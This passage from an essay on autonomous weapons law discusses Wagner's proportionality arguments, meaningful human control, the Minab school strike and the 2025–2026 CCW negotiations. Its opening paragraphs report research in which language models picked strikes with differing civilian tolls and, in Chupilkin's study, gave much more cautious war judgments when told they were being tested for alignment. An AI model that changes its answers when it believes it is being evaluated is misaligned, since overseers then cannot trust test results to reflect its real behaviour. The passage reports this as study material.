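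Other experiments suggest that models trade civilian harm for military advantage at rates that nobody chose. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three models and assigned an expected number of civilian deaths to each strike on a civilian or dual-use target. The strikes that LLaMA-3.1 selected averaged 28.4 expected deaths, compared with 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across all models, the average rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The later strikes were not necessarily excessive, since the military advantage may also have grown as the crisis deepened. But because the models differed in the same scenarios, an army choosing a model would also be choosing a tolerance for civilian harm.

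That tolerance can change with the wording of a prompt. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, collected 12,800 judgments from 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given high or low values for its chance of success, civilian victims and three other factors. In half the trials, Chupilkin added a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from 20.72 to 7.29. Without that sentence, the chance of success was the most influential factor for 17 of the 20 models; with it, civilian victims became the most influential for 12. Deciding to start a war is a different legal question from deciding on a single attack, but a commander who relied on a model to weigh lives against success would still want the weights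 not to depend on how the prompt was worded.

None of these studies compares how much civilian harm models and officers would accept for the same target. Researchers could give models the scenarios that De Wijze and colleagues used and check whether the answers fall within the officers' range and stay there when the wording changes. Shoker and Dorsey would add time pressure and human operators to such a test, because a model that does well on a static benchmark may behave very differently in a targeting process where people have seconds to check each output.

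### The targets that remain

If an attack brings some military advantage and is not expected to harm civilians, it is proportionate, and nobody has to decide how much civilian harm that advantage would justify. This explains why Wagner makes an exception for remote targets with minimal civilian presence, and why he requires certainty about both conditions at the start of the mission. Without that certainty, the machine might come upon civilians later and have to weigh harm to them against military advantage, which he thinks it cannot do.

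"Minimal" is not quite zero, so even here the person who launches the weapon still has to make some judgment. Wagner's position is therefore closer to Schmitt and Thurnher's than it sounds. They would let a commander accept in advance a small, fixed amount of civilian harm from attacks the commander will not see, whereas Wagner wants the possibility of such harm almost ruled out before launch.

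## What the argument implies for human control and the Geneva talks

If machines cannot make the judgments that distinction and proportionality require, armies could keep a person available to make them. Wagner calls for something like this in his 2012 chapter, where he says that an autonomous weapon system that lacks important information must either abort its attack or request human input. The second option allows a person to resolve a doubt that would otherwise make the army lose its target.

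The rule works only if the machine detects that something is missing. If software mistook the boys' kirpans for weapons with high confidence, it would not send a query. Sending one also requires a communications link, which an enemy may jam.

In 2014, Wagner recommended holding back any deployment of fully autonomous systems until their legality is established and the ethical and political questions have answers that "would generally be supported by the international community". A state would normally establish legality through a weapons review. But in his 2019 review of Boothby's book, Wagner notes long-standing doubts about how well the duty to conduct such reviews works. His legal condition therefore depends on a procedure that he has little reason to trust.

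Wagner also wants states to settle, before any deployment, who would answer for an unlawful attack. Otherwise he foresees "organized irresponsibility", in which many people contribute to a killing and nobody is clearly to blame. He argues that a machine has no moral agency and cannot be punished, and that switching it off leaves the same code running in every other machine of its type. A programmer might be negligent, but the code may come from several sources and behave in ways that none of its writers could foresee. The people who field the weapon will probably not understand the code. A US Department of Defense directive requires them to act with appropriate care, which Wagner considers laudable but insufficient if they cannot fully predict what the system will do. This problem could persist even if machines became better than soldiers at recognizing civilians.

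### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many states call for "meaningful human control", a proposed requirement that people keep enough understanding of and influence over each use of force. The British advocacy group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and states have never agreed on a definition. The word "meaningful" excludes merely pressing a button when a computer prompts for approval.

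Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) explains the worry behind the phrase. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever fits a generalized target profile, so its user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The group also welcomed draft wording that treated weapons requiring "only nominal human input after activation" as autonomous. Wagner saw the same danger in 2014, when military planners insisted that a human would stay in the loop. Several of their models made a team of operators responsible for a much larger force, and he pointed out that an operator might have no time to oversee a particular action.

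Nobody has settled how much understanding and influence is enough, so the phrase covers very different arrangements. One state could require a person to approve each target, while another could let a commander limit the area, duration and target types before launch and then lose contact with the weapon. The implications of Wagner's argument for that choice depend on why he thinks a person should decide.

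### Skill or authority

On a skill reading of Wagner, people should make these judgments because machines make them badly, so the case for human control no longer holds once machines become good enough. On an authority reading, the law requires a person to make the value choice, however competent the machine is.

Wagner's hedges about the technology of 2012 support the skill reading. By 2019 he was praising Boothby for neither trusting technology to deliver capabilities that nobody had yet shown to be attainable nor believing that AWS would never satisfy distinction, proportionality and precautions. Wagner called this position sensible partly because it leaves room for future technology to solve "what seems today to be an intractable problem". If the law reserved the choice for people, no advance in technology could solve that problem.

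Wagner's acceptance of existing weapons law as the standard supports the same conclusion. The rules in Additional Protocol I do not explicitly require a human to make each decision. Article 57 does address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people, but a commander who launches an AWS with preset limits has also planned and decided upon an attack. The authority reading needs the further premise that the commander may not leave the value choice in a particular attack to software, and article 57 does not state this.

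Wagner's account of proportionality nevertheless gives the authority reading some support, because better computing cannot settle how many lives a military advantage is worth. Engineers could train a model to imitate reasonable commanders, but someone would still have to choose which ones. A person therefore still makes the value choice, however skilled the machine is, but may make it months before the attack and without knowing of the target.

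Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, rejects the skill reading for decisions to kill. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), she calls leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm a fundamental ethical concern and "not something that you can fix with better technology". Her objection is moral, and a state could accept it without believing that IHL already forbids weapons that make such decisions. It would fit among the ethical questions in Wagner's 2014 recommendation.

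### Restraint and human error

In 2025 the international lawyer Yuval Shany argued for human involvement on grounds that do not depend on how skilled the machine is. Human soldiers can hold back where the law permits force. An enemy conscript washing in a river is a lawful target, and a machine that attacks every lawful target it finds would kill him, but a soldier who sees him may decide to let him live.

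Programmers could write some restraint into the software, such as an order to ignore soldiers far from the front, but that would be a general policy set in advance, and it would spare only the people the programmers had thought of. Still, the argument goes beyond Wagner's, because distinction and proportionality do not protect the conscript. A machine that kills him has not failed either of Wagner's tests.

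In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller objects that critics who make such arguments compare machines with an idealized person who perceives accurately, reasons well and keeps emotions under control. He cites psychological research showing how badly bias, fear, anger and fatigue distort soldiers' decisions in combat. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with IHL better than human soldiers do.

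Heller's objection is strong against the skill reading, because Wagner assumes in his kirpan example that soldiers would understand what they saw. It is much weaker against the authority reading, which requires only that a person make the choice and answer for it. But if a machine would kill fewer civilians than the people it replaced, anyone who insists on a human decision still has to explain why having one justifies the additional deaths.

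A 2026 strike shows that human involvement in targeting may be a weak safeguard. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, an attack on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven is not an AWS, because people make the decisions it supports. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

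A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many people work in parallel, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. If the press reports are right, people had warnings that could have stopped the attack and did not act on them. A rule that only requires human approval would not have prevented this. The person who approves also needs current information, enough time to examine it and a real opportunity to refuse.

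### The Geneva talks and the draft of December 2025

States discuss these questions in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons and has 128 parties. Experts held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has met since 2017. In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles, including that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. States did not agree on what should follow, and the proposals listed in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* ranged from a binding instrument to no further legal measures.

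In 2023 the parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The mandate is quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then circulated successive drafts, known as the rolling text. Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland and other states contributed a paper on the "human element" in 2025, and the chair wrote one on human judgment and control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. States also had draft articles based on IHL to consider.

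The drafts do not use the word "meaningful". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18 (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems), instead contains the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to the draft, states should ensure such control by:

- operating the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
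- making sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- preventing the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- making sure that they can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
- confining it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

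These measures address several of Wagner's worries. The limits on area and targets resemble his exception for remote targets, but they do not require certainty that civilians are absent. The rule on mission parameters matters for preset limits on civilian harm, because such a limit reflects a commander's value choice only while the commander's setting stays in force. The rule could also restrict the self-adjusting limits that Schmitt and Thurnher envisaged.

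The draft supports both readings of Wagner. It states that human judgment and control "is needed to ensure" compliance with international law, which makes control a means of compliance. A state with a sufficiently reliable machine could therefore argue that it no longer needed human control. But the draft also requires a human to assess the legal obligations and states that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Neither provision has an exception for machines that perform well. However, the draft does not require a new human assessment before each attack, so a commander might meet the assessment requirement at launch.

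In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch went further and asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. It said that the idea mattered more than the exact term. It also objected to the removal of wording that required the weapons' effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use. Wagner's argument about responsibility supports restoring that wording, because a commander can hardly answer for effects that nobody could have predicted or explained.

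### The report of September 2026

The GGE's final session ran from August 31 to September 4, 2026. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that on the last day opposition from the United States and Russia still put agreement in doubt. The group nevertheless adopted a report by consensus the same day, with a set of elements weaker than the December draft.

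The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced out several safeguards during the bargaining, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) adds from the same report that diplomats from the two countries deleted wording on "predictable and reliable" operation in the final 15 hours. The Post's report cited anonymous sources. Austria complained publicly that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them.

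The phrase on control also changed, to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy later said that humans exercise this control "directly or indirectly", according to an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Indirect control could well include limits that a commander sets before launch. France told the same meeting that the report lacked limits on a system's ability to modify its mission parameters, the safeguard such preset limits most need.

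The report also describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this may cover a changing network in which one sensor finds a target, another component validates it and a third attacks. Wagner mostly imagined a single machine, such as one at a gate or above a village. With a network, a state would have to establish which components contributed to the targeting judgment before it could show that anyone controlled that judgment.

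### A new treaty or existing law

Automated Decision Research reports that by September 2026 more than 70 states supported using the GGE's elements as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 that had joined a Brazilian statement a year earlier. Austria wants a protocol that separates acceptable from unacceptable weapons, and warns that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. South Africa and Panama also called for negotiations at the preparatory meeting. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept one that combines binding and political commitments.

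Russia and the United States have argued that existing law suffices. At the preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It called human control important for compliance and wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. The United States praised the group's work on human judgment and asked for more time to clarify how existing rules apply. India supported further deliberation and warned against stigmatizing the technology, according to the United Nations transcript.

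Like the opponents of a treaty, Wagner judges new weapons by existing law. But he concludes that this law already rules out AWS in nearly all operations, whereas Russia told the meeting that such weapons could bring large humanitarian advantages. Under Wagner's argument, an attack can be unlawful without a treaty, so a treaty would mainly help settle disputed interpretations and support weak national reviews.

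There is no sign that Wagner influenced the talks. He lectured on autonomous weapons and the CCW at Giessen in Germany in 2015, according to the University of Miami's *Professor Markus Wagner Presents on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The campaign Stop Killer Robots lists his 2012 chapter on its website. In its summary, the campaign says Wagner concludes that current technology cannot operate within the law of armed conflict, but it leaves out his exception for remote targets.

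The CCW review conference opened on November 16, 2026, and ended early on Saturday, November 21. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The United States proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to NPR. Because the CCW decides by consensus, any party could block the result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to make it binding.

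Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed overnight. At about 2:00 a.m., a proposal was made to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favors a treaty, but news agencies reported the same outcome.

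The ICRC has proposed rules that would avoid some of Wagner's hardest cases. In a working paper for the September session, ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to military objectives by nature. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC, 2026), published after the conference, repeated the call for a ban on anti-personnel systems. Under these rules, no machine could lawfully target the boys with the kirpans, and none would have to work out whether a bridge had become a military objective. The tank beside the apartment block would still be a permissible kind of target, so someone would still have to decide how many residents' deaths destroying it would justify.
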